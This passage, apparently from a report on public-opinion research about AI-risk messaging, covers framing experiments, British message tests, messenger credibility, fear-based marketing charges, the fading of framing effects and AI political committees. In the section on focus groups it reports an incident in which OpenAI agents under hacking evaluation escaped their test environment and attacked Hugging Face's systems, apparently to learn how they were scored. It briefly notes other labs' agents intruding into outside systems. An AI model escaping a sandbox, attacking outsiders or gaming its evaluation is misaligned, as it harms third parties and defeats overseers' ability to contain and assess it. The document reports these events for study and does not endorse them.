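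The table shows how each text changed answers relative to the control group. In the Georgia State experiment, the beliefs were about AI's impact on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life. In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, the beliefs were about AI's impact on the environment, and the regulation was environmental.

| Experiment | Text | Belief that AI's impact is positive | Support for regulation |
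|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia State (scale 1 to 7) | Benefits | +0.40 | No significant change |
| | Risks | −0.80 | +0.21 |
| Brodeur and colleagues (scale −100 to 100) | Benefits | +20.5 | −4.2 (not significant) |
| | Risks | −29.4 | +5.4 |

In the Georgia State experiment, the risk text's effect on support for regulation was about a quarter of its effect on beliefs. In the other experiment it was about a fifth. Neither risk text explained how a rule would help, so the smaller effect on support fits Roniger's finding that people need to believe a rule would work before they support it. The control group in the second experiment also already favoured regulation, with an average of about 42.

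The benefit texts did not clearly reduce support for regulation, which matters to people who want faster development. Someone can come to like AI more and still want the government to supervise it. Praise for AI did more to increase support for funding it. The optimistic environmental text raised support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15.4 points, though partly because the text was about buildings and so closely matched the subsidy.

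Negative texts also affected people's wider views more than positive ones did. People who read about AI's electricity use became 10.5 points more negative about AI's effect on humanity in general, while the optimistic text made no significant difference. The Georgia State risk article reduced people's confidence in science as well as in AI, which could be a drawback for campaigners who support both AI rules and scientific research.

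The Georgia State researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but they couldn't apply this rule to the control group, which had no article to read. If the researchers meant the three groups to be equal in size, each article group lost at least a third of its members. Those who remained were probably more patient or more interested in AI than the control group, which may explain some of the measured effects. The comparison between the two articles is more reliable because the same cutoff applied to both groups.

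In the environmental experiment, the 5.4-point rise in support for regulation is significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.027), which is based on the assumption, made in advance, that bad news can't reduce support. The test is legitimate because the researchers had registered their prediction of a rise, but a two-sided test would narrowly miss the usual threshold.

The effects on general opinions of AI were larger than those Bingaman and colleagues got from single sentences, perhaps because whole articles contain more reasons. Their earlier experiment also tested pictures, which made no overall difference by themselves but changed the effect of the words. Support for AI was highest (2.70 out of 4) among people who saw the hopeful sentence with pictures representing the voice assistants Alexa and Siri, and lowest (2.22) among those who saw the frightening sentence with menacing film robots.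 That gap of 0.48 exaggerates the effect because it compares the best and worst of 16 combinations. With about 120 people in each combination, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.3 points.

### Five messages in Britain

The British study of five policy messages also shows how persuasive people find appeals to particular values. *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) reports the survey, which the research organisation Diffusion ran in November and December 2025 with a weighted sample of 2,774 adults. Everyone heard a recording of each message and, as it played, moved a slider between 0 and 100 to show how persuasive they found it. They then gave each message a considered rating.

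- The copyright message appealed to fairness. It accused American technology firms of using artists' work without permission or payment: "That's not progress, it's robbery."
- The regulator message appealed to safety. It asked the government to let an independent body test, audit and switch off dangerous systems.
- The workers message combined national pride with fairness and asked for workers and unions to have a seat at the table.
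- The long-term message appealed to human control and warned of bioweapons and systems that nobody could stop.
- The growth message promised better health care and thriving businesses, with clear rules for the most serious threats.

The copyright message got the highest considered rating (75.4), ahead of the messages about the regulator (72.7 in one part of the report and 70.4 in another) and workers (72.2). The growth message got the lowest (67.1). The long-term message was rated lowest while the recordings played (66.1), but people rated it higher after reflection.

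Like the Seismic ranking, these ratings don't show whether anyone's opinion changed. The top and bottom messages are only eight points apart, and both are well above the neutral score of 50. Stone attributes the best scores to naming an actor, a harm and a remedy, but with only five messages that differ in many ways, the ratings can't establish that.

The results are more useful for showing which values divide people. Stone sorted the public into six groups by their attitudes to AI. The group most favourable to business rated the copyright recording 75.5 as it ended, and one of the most critical groups rated it 75.6. The workers message was more divisive, with a considered rating of 79.4 among the most alarmed group and 69.6 among people who were hopeful about AI and wanted rules. It opened with the people who built Britain "on the factory floor, on the docks, and on the high street", which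 some members of later focus groups disliked. A council officer in Birmingham said, "It's written about us." Another participant suggested keeping the argument but talking about call centres, hospitals and warehouses instead.

In a separate question, people chose between reining in the power of billionaires and supporting the businesses behind new technology. According to the report's online edition, *UK Compass*, 90% of Green voters and 55% of voters for the right-wing populist party Reform UK chose to rein in billionaires, as did 47% of Conservatives. Reining in billionaires therefore has some support across the political spectrum, but this result doesn't show that mentioning them makes anyone more likely to support AI rules.

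Diffusion tested two versions of the argument against billionaires. One appealed to fairness, saying they were enriching themselves at the expense of people's jobs and wages. The other, closer to an appeal to liberty, said they were taking control of too much of people's lives. Stone writes that the control version did slightly better among the most populist groups, but the report's own chart shows the fairness version ahead in the most alarmed group, by 91% to 85%. The control version did better among the people most favourable to business (42% to 31%). This fits moral reframing, since people who admire successful companies may still resent being controlled by them, but the gap could also be due to chance because this group is a small part of the sample.

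The study also included a randomized experiment on national independence. People rated how important it was for the government to create strong laws on AI. A random third saw the added words "rather than relying on technology from the United States", and another third saw "before China does". The US wording raised the balance of opinion by 10 points, while the China wording raised it by only 2 and lowered it in some groups. But the US wording also changed the question, so people who dislike depending on American companies could answer "important" whatever they thought of strong laws.

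### One demand for two audiences

Suppose that a campaign wants independent experts to test powerful AI systems before companies release them. Here is an invented version for a conservative audience:

"Parents are responsible for what comes into their homes, and they can't meet that responsibility if nobody has checked what a machine will tell their children. Americans have long expected people who build powerful things to answer for them. Independent experts should have to test a powerful AI system and publish what they find before a company releases it."

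And one for a progressive audience:

"When an AI system goes wrong, the first people it hurts are often those with the least power to fight back, such as a patient, a tenant or someone looking for work. Rich companies should not experiment on them. Before a company releases a powerful AI system, independent experts should have to test it and publish what they find."

Both versions end with the same sentence, so the campaign asks everyone for the same thing. The first appeals to parental authority, personal responsibility and tradition, and the second to care and fairness. Both claim that AI systems can hurt people, and a campaign should be able to support that claim with real cases.

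To test whether the rewriting helps, researchers would randomly give conservatives and progressives one of the two versions, the final sentence alone, or nothing. The final sentence alone is an essential comparison. If it works as well as the longer versions, the moral language adds nothing and people support testing because it sounds sensible. This is a real possibility, because in the British test every group's ratings of the regulator message rose by 11 to 18 points as the recording reached the proposal to test, audit and switch off systems.

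The campaign also needs to know how each version affects the other audience. Imagine that the conservative version raises support by 5 points among conservatives but lowers it by 2 among progressives, compared with the plain sentence. If conservatives make up 40% of a television audience, progressives 30%, and nobody else is affected, the net change is

0.4 × 5 − 0.3 × 2 = +1.4 points

The campaign would do better to send each version only to its intended audience, but people may then wonder why it says different things to different people.

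### Is tailoring a message insincere?

One objection to moral reframing is that it treats people's values as tools for persuading them. A secular campaigner who quotes the Pope to Catholics, or a socialist who praises tradition to conservatives, seems to be pretending to share the audience's values.

However, most policies have more than one good reason behind them, and choosing which to mention isn't dishonest. A doctor may tell one patient that exercise will help him play with his grandchildren and another that it will help her sleep. Both statements are true, whether or not the doctor has grandchildren. In the AI example, a campaigner without children can honestly say that testing would help parents.

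The case is harder when the speaker rejects the value altogether. In "The Idea of Public Reason Revisited" (1997), the philosopher John Rawls considered it legitimate to argue from other people's beliefs to show that they have reasons to accept a proposal, as long as the speaker is open about not sharing those beliefs. An atheist could tell a church group, "I don't share your faith, but your teaching on human dignity seems to me to support this law." This may be more persuasive than pretending, since audiences notice pretence. The Birmingham council officer, for example, complained about a message that was presented as representing people like her but didn't.

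A campaign can test its messages by considering whether it would be happy for both audiences to read both versions. The two AI messages pass because they support the same law and don't contradict each other. A campaign would fail if it told conservatives that the law would leave companies free and told progressives that the law would break companies up.

Appealing to a value openly doesn't always make the appeal acceptable. Feinberg and Willer's argument for health care worked by making conservatives think of the uninsured as diseased. It may have won support for helping those people while increasing disgust at them. A campaign for AI rules could do similar damage by encouraging contempt for foreigners or for people who fall in love with chatbots.

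Even when arguments tailored to different audiences are honest, the people they persuade to support AI testing may disagree about what to test for. Parents who joined to protect their children may want checks for sexual content, tenants' groups may want checks for bias, and the campaigners who started the effort may care most about whether the system could escape human control. These groups could all support a law that says only "test for safety" and then disagree when someone has to write the tests.

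## Who gives the warning, and whether it is believed

Zhang and Dafoe's arms race warning may have done better when it ended with Elon Musk's words than with Stephen Hawking's because of who the two men are. To test this, researchers would have to give people the same warning from different speakers. Most of the evidence on who should warn the public about AI is weaker than such an experiment would provide.

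### Expertise and trustworthiness

Psychologists usually divide a speaker's credibility into expertise, which is whether the speaker knows the truth, and trustworthiness, which is whether the speaker would tell it. The division goes back to Carl Hovland and his colleagues at Yale in the early 1950s. In a 1951 experiment, Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles but credited them to different sources. They told some students that an article about atomic submarines was by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and told others that it came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. More students changed their minds when they trusted the source. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, perhaps because people remembered the argument better than its source.

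People also consider what a speaker stands to gain. In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams found that a convicted criminal was unpersuasive when he argued that prosecutors should have less power, but very persuasive when he argued that they should have more.

Few people doubt that the heads of AI companies know a lot about AI. It is less clear whether their warnings about it go against their own interests. A carmaker that admits its brakes fail will lose sales, so the admission sounds candid. But an AI executive who calls a product dangerous usually means that it is dangerously powerful, and because customers pay for power, the warning may also help to sell the product.

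Suppose that someone sees a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, and then hears a chief executive warn of one. How much the warning should change this estimate depends on how likely the executive would be to give it if there were no danger:

odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it isn't)

Suppose an AI executive would give a warning with 90% probability if the danger were real, and two listeners each start with a 10% estimate that it is. One thinks that such warnings hurt sales, so she might put the chance that the executive would give one without a real danger at 20%. After hearing the warning, she should raise her estimate to 33%. The other thinks that warnings are good for business, might put that chance at 80%, and should raise his estimate only to 11%. These numbers are invented, but they show how two people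 who agree about the executive's expertise can reasonably disagree about whether the warning is candid or just advertising.

According to Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026), talk of danger helps AI companies raise money because it suggests that only a few companies can build the technology safely, but such talk is a scary pitch to consumers.

People who don't sell AI may therefore be more credible. The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults, a fifth of whom trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety. The more trusted sources included university researchers, international bodies, researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists. People who knew least about what current AI can do trusted company executives and engineers as much as university researchers. The institute is itself a non-profit that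 campaigns on AI, so it has an interest in these results.

*Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* analysed surveys of American adults from 2023 to 2025 and found that people viewed AI scientists less favourably than climate scientists or scientists in general. The difference came mainly from a belief that AI science is causing unintended consequences. That belief might make people more likely to believe a scientist's warning about AI, but less willing to leave the solution to scientists.

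People can believe a warning without trusting the person who gives it. In Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), 1,087 adults heard that Musk considers AI more dangerous than nuclear warheads, then recorded spoken answers about whether they trusted him to manage the risk. Many thought his warnings were right, but a majority did not trust him. Several pointed out, without prompting, that he was building the technology he warned about. A sizeable minority thought his intelligence and record made him better placed than most to manage it.

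This is a particular problem for Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that the responsible course is to build the most powerful AI with strong guardrails before less careful competitors do. Someone could believe everything he says about the danger and still not want his company to build that AI.

### The Engagious focus groups

Engagious tested two versions of a case for AI safety rules on conservatives and liberals, the first on 28 and 29 July 2026 and the second on 13 and 20 August. In the first version, the reason given for worrying about a catastrophe was that Musk, Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had all warned of one. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

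That is odd, because Axios (2026) reported in May that Republicans were significantly more likely than Democrats to trust most AI companies. The gap between the parties in OpenAI's reputation score grew from 1 point to 12 in two years. Perhaps people who think well of a company find it hard to believe that its product could kill them. Or the groups may have included a few unusually sceptical conservatives.

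Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who now campaigns for AI safety, thinks the distrust is general. He told Shapira in the interview *Can Republicans STOP AI Doom?* that spending trillions of dollars would probably not move public opinion very much if the message came from big technology companies.

For the second version, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of a real event. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test was scored.

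Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious says the account had a sizeable persuasive effect, and that people no longer dismissed catastrophic risk as fearmongering. The argument that worked for men and women of both ideologies had four steps:

1. **Current problems:** jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and loss of privacy.
2. **Emerging problems:** the Hugging Face incident, presented as a case of an AI system escaping, hacking others and deceiving people.
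3. **Future problems:** people using AI to cause a catastrophe, people using it to control others, and AI becoming a threat on its own.
4. **Government action:** tests by the Department of Energy, compulsory reports of worrying incidents, a "kill switch" for emergencies, stronger export controls on chips, state laws if Congress does nothing, and more say for citizens over data centres.

The fourth step may not depend on the third, because participants in the first round supported the six measures whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. The Hugging Face account seems to have raised perceived risk, but the results don't show that it raised support for the measures. A campaign for only these six measures could perhaps leave out extinction, but a campaign to ban superintelligence probably couldn't.

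Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation". Some liberals worried that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them badly. Some conservative men objected that American rules would not bind China, but most of them supported a binding international agreement rather than an AI race with China.

The first script also included the claim that AI is making people dumber. The claim did poorly because people who used AI did not think it had made them dumber, though they worried about its effects on children. Engagious replaced it with "AI is dehumanizing", which scored much better, especially with liberals. The new wording may have worked because it criticises the technology without insulting its users.

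Engagious also tested an optimistic script, and it failed. Participants did not believe its claims about miraculous gains in health, longevity, food production and the economy. They also doubted that AI would solve its own energy problem or serve as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. More modest optimism may do better. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* asked American voters about various statements on AI. The most popular of the favourable statements was one by Altman about faster scientific progress, with which 38% agreed and 18% disagreed.

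These findings come from small groups, and Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two versions. It also made several changes at once in the second script, dropping the executives, adding the incident, replacing "dumber" with "dehumanizing", and admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction. That admission could have had a large effect by itself, since it answered an objection before anyone raised it. Participants responded by mentioning *The Terminator*, *I, Robot* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

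A proper test would randomly assign people to read the executives' warnings, the Hugging Face account, both or neither. The effects might be smaller now, because more people will already have heard about the incident.

Engagious's summary does not name the client or give group sizes. It would be worth finding out who paid for the research before relying on it. The summary calls the optimistic script the "opposition" script, which suggests that the client wants stricter rules and that nobody had much reason to make the optimistic script a good one.

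Still, an incident could plausibly persuade people whom executives cannot. A listener who suspects Altman of exaggerating will discount his warning, but it is hard to see what OpenAI would gain from its agents attacking another company. In the AI Impacts test, too, an appeal to expert opinion did worse than every other argument.

Some campaigners have looked for better messengers instead. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* describes how a group called Humans First hopes to mobilise the right through Amy Kremer, whose loyalty to President Trump is not in doubt. But a woman who helped organise a protest against a New Jersey data centre after seeing a Facebook advertisement told Transformer that she knew nothing about Kremer. She cared about the data centre, which suggests that the messenger may matter less for local issues than campaigners think.

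### Why people rejected the 2023 comparison

In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement included no argument, so it relied on the signatories' credibility and the comparison with those two risks to persuade readers.

The research organisation Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. It then put the statement to a new sample and asked people to explain their answers. In this sample 31.2% disagreed, or about 340 people, judging by the published percentages. Their comments fell into these themes, and some comments fitted more than one:

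| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

Many people in the first group objected to the comparison. They thought pandemics or nuclear war were plainly more serious, or asked why the statement left out climate change. The signatories had written "alongside", which doesn't mean "equal to", but many readers took the sentence as a ranking. Someone who rejects the ranking might still want strict rules for AI, so the comparison may have reduced support for the statement.

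Younger people were more likely than older people to say that other priorities mattered more (43.3% compared with 27.8%). With about 170 people in each group, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but Rethink Priorities had not planned this comparison in advance and recommends repeating it with a larger sample.

Very few people called the danger science fiction, whereas Engagious's participants talked about films constantly. The difference may be because Engagious's script included the subject.

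One reader of the analysis suggested adding climate change to the list. Another predicted that this would annoy people on the right who dislike the subject and people on the left who would feel it trivialised climate change. Nobody seems to have tested either idea. Researchers could randomly assign people to read the original sentence, a version with climate change, a version with no comparison, or a version that warns of severe harm instead of extinction.

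The same reasons might not come up in such a test, because people often don't know why they hold an opinion and make up an explanation when someone asks. A person who finds the idea of AI extinction silly may write that nuclear war is more urgent, because that answer sounds more considered.

A different reader blamed the messengers, whom he described as mostly nerdy white men like himself. He suspected that people judge AI risk by whether anyone like them is worried. Rethink Priorities replied that women in its surveys were more supportive than men of a pause and of regulation. This is evidence against a large effect, but women might be even more worried if more of the messengers were women.

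### The charge that AI companies sell through fear

In April 2026 Anthropic said it would limit access to its model Claude Mythos because the model's hacking abilities would be too dangerous in the wrong hands. Sam Altman called this "fear-based marketing". According to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026), he compared it to threatening to drop a bomb on people and then offering to sell them a shelter for $100 million. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026) places his remark beside Amodei's warning of a "serious employment crisis", which Amodei gave right after Anthropic unveiled the model.

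Altman runs Anthropic's main rival, so his accusation was also a kind of marketing. The business magazine Fast Company points out that OpenAI released its own security tool soon afterwards and also restricted access to it. Either both companies had found the same sales technique, or both had built something they were reluctant to give to everyone.

People with very different politics make the charge. In March 2026 David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, said that AI executives were "scaring the bejeezus out of the public". The Los Angeles Times' *Americans want AI safety, Trump doesn't. Guess who's winning* (2026) recounts that in September Trump called the concern an "AI Hoax" and Vice President JD Vance called the industry's requests for regulation a "Trojan horse". On the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, Alex Hanna, a critic of the industry, complained about eminent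 AI scientists who lend their credibility to talk of existential risk. She had a point about expertise, since knowing how to build an AI system doesn't make someone good at predicting what it will do to society.

These critics variously accuse the companies of using fear to attract customers, raise money from investors, or win rules that keep smaller competitors out. It is doubtful that fear attracts ordinary consumers, because only 26% of voters viewed AI positively in an NBC poll that Axios cites. The claim about investors is more believable. Axios quotes Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, as saying that the warnings are partly fundraising, partly self-justification and probably partly ego.

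Some executives use fear of rivals in a similar way. Alex Karp heads Palantir, which sells software to the military. He argues that AI companies would struggle to justify disrupting society if they didn't also support the military.

One reply is that the warnings are honest. Paul Keary, who runs a firm that advises executives, told Axios that some of his peers see them as genuine concern. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that if companies wanted to spread fear, they would not discourage their own employees from talking about existential risk, and the most worried employees would not feel they had to resign to speak. This is good evidence against the idea that the companies want as much alarm as possible. But a company could benefit from its chief executive's carefully worded warnings and still want to silence an engineer who might say something worse.

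People who resign are harder to accuse of salesmanship. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned of superhuman systems that people in the industry fear "could kill us all" by the end of the decade (Queally, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI ‘Could Kill Us All’*). NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, so the warning probably cost him money. He was not a leading expert, though. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes him as a low-level employee who had been there four months, and says his warning had 142 million views on X within about a day and a half. Views don't measure belief, but his junior position clearly didn't stop people from paying attention.

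Another reply is that events have confirmed the warnings. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) lists intrusions into other organisations' systems by agents belonging to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. These incidents support the companies' earlier warnings about hacking, but they give much less support to forecasts of mass unemployment or extinction, so a listener should judge each warning separately.

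Politicians who dismiss the warnings have interests too. The Los Angeles Times column suggests that Trump wants to protect an AI boom that is supporting the economy. Nearly everyone on both sides has something to gain, so that alone is not enough reason to discredit a speaker.

### When frightening people is legitimate

Frightening people isn't wrong in itself. A doctor who describes lung cancer to a smoker is doing her job, because the danger is real, she doesn't exaggerate it, and the smoker can do something about it. Warnings about AI and about China should meet the same conditions.

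A warning should match the evidence, including evidence that experts disagree. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that most AI experts in universities and industry saw no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. The Hugging Face incident came later and may have changed some minds. It showed that AI agents could escape from a test and attack outsiders together, but not that they would try to kill people or that they would succeed. A campaigner who moves from hacking to extinction, as in Engagious's script, should explain the steps in between and admit that those steps are uncertain.

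People should be about as frightened as the danger warrants. This is difficult for extinction, because the harm is so large that even a tiny probability seems to justify any amount of alarm. A speaker who says that AI could kill everyone should also say roughly how likely this is, or the audience will have to guess. Trump's claim that "whoever wins AI, wins" has the same fault, because he doesn't say what losing would involve or how likely a given safety rule is to cause it.

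Frightening people who can do nothing about a risk makes them miserable without doing any good, and it may be dangerous. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly written about existential risk from AI and posted on PauseAI's public forum. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that violence could seem like the lesser evil to a radicalised young man who believes that everyone will otherwise die.

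One case doesn't show that warnings cause violence. Police also arrested two people, reportedly unconnected to him, for shooting at the same house. But anyone who tells the public that everyone may die has a duty to say which lawful actions would help and to plainly reject violence.

The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that AI safety groups are recruiting online content creators, while super PACs with Silicon Valley money try to limit restrictions on the industry. Followers tend to trust these creators as they would a friend. Viewers should know when a campaign has paid for a video, whichever side it supports.

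Honest people can still do lasting damage to their cause with a dated prediction that fails. Suppose the public sees a 60% chance that a campaign group is careful. A careful group's confident predictions come true 90% of the time and a careless group's 30%. If the group confidently predicts a disaster by 2030 and nothing happens, the chance that it is careful falls to

(0.6 × 0.1) ÷ (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.7) ≈ 18%

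Suppose the group had instead said there was a one-in-five chance of disaster. If careful groups are right about such odds, nothing happens 80% of the time. If careless groups exaggerate them, nothing happens perhaps 95% of the time. The same quiet year would lower the group's credibility only from 60% to about 56%. These numbers are invented too, and in practice many people would forget the odds and remember only the predicted disaster.

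Coxon's warning mentions the end of the decade. Slingshot Strategies read its respondents an AI executive's statement that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Both men said "could", but opponents are unlikely to repeat that word. When Trump attacked the "AI Hoax", he compared it to global warming, "where everyone was going to die from extreme heat", and asked what had happened. Climate scientists never predicted that everyone would die of heat by now, and deaths from heat are rising. Since even a prediction that scientists never made can be used against an unrelated cause, opponents will certainly use AI researchers' actual predictions against them.

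## How framing effects fare outside the experiment

In most experiments on AI messages, people heard only one side and answered questions a few minutes later. In public life, they may ignore the message, hear a politician contradict it or forget it within weeks, and all of these shrink its effect. Researchers have studied how much they shrink it, though mostly on subjects other than AI.

### Choice, competition and forgetting

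In *Changing Minds or Changing Channels?* (2013), Kevin Arceneaux and Martin Johnson made some people watch partisan news programmes and let others switch to entertainment. The programmes had weaker effects when people could switch, because many of the viewers they might have influenced watched something else. Campaigners who warn about AI have a similar problem, because people who have never thought about the subject are probably the easiest to persuade but are also the least likely to click on an article about it.

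People who choose to read an argument about AI risk will usually hear a reply sooner or later. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and James Druckman gave people arguments about whether to limit urban growth and whether to let an extremist group hold a rally. Other people had already rated how strong the arguments were. Preserving open space, for example, was a strong argument for limiting growth, and the economic cost was a strong argument against it. When people read strong arguments from both sides, the effects roughly cancelled out. A strong argument beat a weak one even when people read the weak one more often.

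This favors a campaign that has better arguments than its opponents but less money. It doesn't show how to write such arguments, though, because Chong and Druckman identified the strong ones by asking people which were strong. For AI, the obvious test would be to show people the protective security argument and the race argument together, because most voters will hear both. Some of the arguments in the AI Impacts poll seemed to lose their effect when people also saw counterarguments.

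The timing of opposing messages also matters. In a second study, published in 2010, Chong and Druckman separated the messages by days or weeks. Most people gave more weight to whichever message they had read last, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. But people who had thought carefully about the first message and formed an opinion as they read it tended to keep that opinion.

Some effects fade faster than others. When Alan Gerber and colleagues randomly varied where and when television advertisements for the governor of Texas ran in 2006, the advertisements strongly affected voters' preferences, but the effect soon disappeared. The effects of newspaper opinion articles seem to last longer. In a 2018 study by Alexander Coppock and colleagues, the articles' effects on policy opinions were still detectable after a month. This may be because articles give readers reasons they can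 remember, rather than only the impression left by a 30-second advertisement.

Amsalem and Zoizner combined 138 experiments on political framing in *Real, but Limited*. On average, frames had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour. Effects were small in experiments where people saw competing frames. Most of the AI experiments measured attitudes after a single message, so they tested framing under the conditions where it works best.

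Frames may have even less effect once an issue has become partisan. *Reality Bites* (Bechtel et al., 2015) found that during a heated Swiss referendum on immigration, frames in either direction led voters to fall back on their existing party loyalties. AI has not become that partisan in the United States. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, few people thought either party had an advantage in handling AI, but about three-quarters of Democrats said AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). If that gap widens, messages that now appeal to both parties may stop doing so.

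### A worked example

Suppose that a campaign wants a law requiring safety tests for AI systems. All the numbers here are invented. The campaign's message raises support by 6 percentage points among people who read it, and a quarter of the public does. The immediate effect on public opinion is

0.25 × 6 = 1.5 points

If the effect halves every two weeks and the vote on the law is six weeks away, what remains on the day is

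1.5 × ½ × ½ × ½ ≈ 0.19 points

Two weeks before the vote, opponents say that the law would let China win. Their message is weaker, lowering support by 4 points, and it reaches only 15% of the public. But it has had less time to fade:

0.15 × 4 × ½ = 0.30 points

Support for the law ends up 0.11 points lower than if nobody had said anything, even though the campaign had the better message and the bigger audience.

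Suppose instead that each effect falls to half its size within two weeks and then stays there, which is closer to what happened with the opinion articles. The campaign keeps 0.75 points, the opponents still take away 0.30, and support ends up 0.45 points higher. Which side wins therefore depends on how the effects fade, and hardly any of the AI experiments included a follow-up survey to measure this.

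The example also assumes that the two effects add together, but a direct reply might make people discount the first message altogether, or remind them of it.

None of these changes would be visible in an ordinary opinion poll. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, and even the campaign's initial gain was only 1.5 points.

### What campaigns found when they tested their own advertisements

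In *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed 146 experiments that American campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020 through a testing company called Swayable. The experiments covered 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 people. Each advertisement supported a Democrat or attacked a Republican. Some people saw one of these advertisements, while others saw an unrelated public service video, such as one about smoking or texting while driving. The archive includes every experiment of this type that Swayable ran in the period, so those with disappointing results were not left out.

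The average advertisement moved voting intentions by 2.3 percentage points in 2018. In 2020 it moved them by 1.2 points in races below the presidency and by 0.8 in the presidential race. Some advertisements were better than others. The standard deviation of their true effects, after removing the variation due to chance, was 1.4, 0.5 and 0.3 points respectively. (The article printed the first of these as 1.5, which the *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects.)

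These differences are tiny in absolute terms, but they are typically about half the size of the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, the best of five advertisements would be about 60% more effective than the average. Testing wouldn't always identify the best one, so a campaign would gain less than this, but Hewitt and colleagues calculate that it would still be worth spending over 10% of a media budget on testing.

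It was much harder to predict which advertisements would work best. Research assistants coded them for features that academics and consultants consider important, such as a negative tone, an appeal to anger or enthusiasm, the type of messenger and the use of facts. Features that worked in 2018 often didn't work in 2020. In 39 comparisons across the three sets of elections, only one feature had a consistent and statistically significant effect. In both 2020 sets, "pushier" advertisements did more to improve people's opinion of the candidate, but they didn't win more votes.

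This should make anyone cautious about calling fear, security or values the best way to talk about AI. If decades of theory can't predict which of two campaign advertisements will do better, a handful of AI experiments probably can't show which of these arguments will work best.

There are some reasons to hope that AI messages are more predictable. The archive excludes advertisements about issues, and all of its campaigns leaned left. Hewitt and colleagues also compared existing advertisements, which differ in many ways, so other differences could have hidden a real effect of tone. The research assistants often disagreed about vague qualities like pushiness, which would make any effect harder to find. Hewitt and colleagues also looked at other experiments that tested policy advertisements twice, six months apart, and found that those that did better the first time tended to do better again.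 A campaign that tests its messages can therefore expect the results to be useful for a while.

The effects in these surveys are far larger than the effects of advertising in real elections. For the 2020 races below the presidency, the estimated average effect was 1.51 points in the surveys and about 0.015 points in the elections, a ratio of about 100 to 1. If the same ratio applied to AI, a message that raised support for safety testing by 6 points in an experiment would raise it by 0.06 points outside it.

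That is probably too pessimistic. Kalla and Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments and found that campaign contact almost never persuaded meaningful numbers of people in general elections between a Republican and a Democrat. Most voters in such elections need only the party label. They found more persuasion in primaries and in votes on ballot measures, where party labels help voters less. An AI safety law is currently more like a ballot measure, although that could change.

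### AI committees in the 2026 elections

Two networks of political committees tried to influence AI policy through the 2026 American elections. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million, is backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It supports a single national policy instead of separate state laws. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, lead Public First, which favours safety rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's advocacy arm in February 2026.

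Leading the Future's allies promoted a national policy by talking about jobs and American leadership, an optimistic version of the race argument. Their best-known attack was on Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state AI safety law, and was running for Congress. One of their main lines of attack was about his former job at Palantir and the company's work for the immigration authorities, which was an effective subject in a Democratic primary but had little to do with AI safety.

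Public First's early advertisements praised two Republican senators, Marsha Blackburn for protecting children online and Pete Ricketts for trying to keep advanced chips out of China. The message about Blackburn used a value frame, and the one about Ricketts presented China as the danger while supporting a restriction rather than faster development, but neither warned about extinction.

Both sides could have good reasons for these choices. A committee that wants to defeat a candidate will use whatever voters dislike most about him, which may not be the issue the committee cares about. This makes the results hard to interpret. Voters who reject a candidate over immigration haven't rejected his views on AI. Politicians may still conclude that it's dangerous to annoy the AI industry, so the money could influence legislators without changing voters' opinions of AI.

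Nobody appears to have published a randomised test of these advertisements. Election results are a poor substitute, because committees often support candidates who were likely to win anyway. In a better study, researchers would randomly choose which districts or households see an advertisement, then ask residents about AI rules as well as the candidates.

### How American concern has changed since 2021

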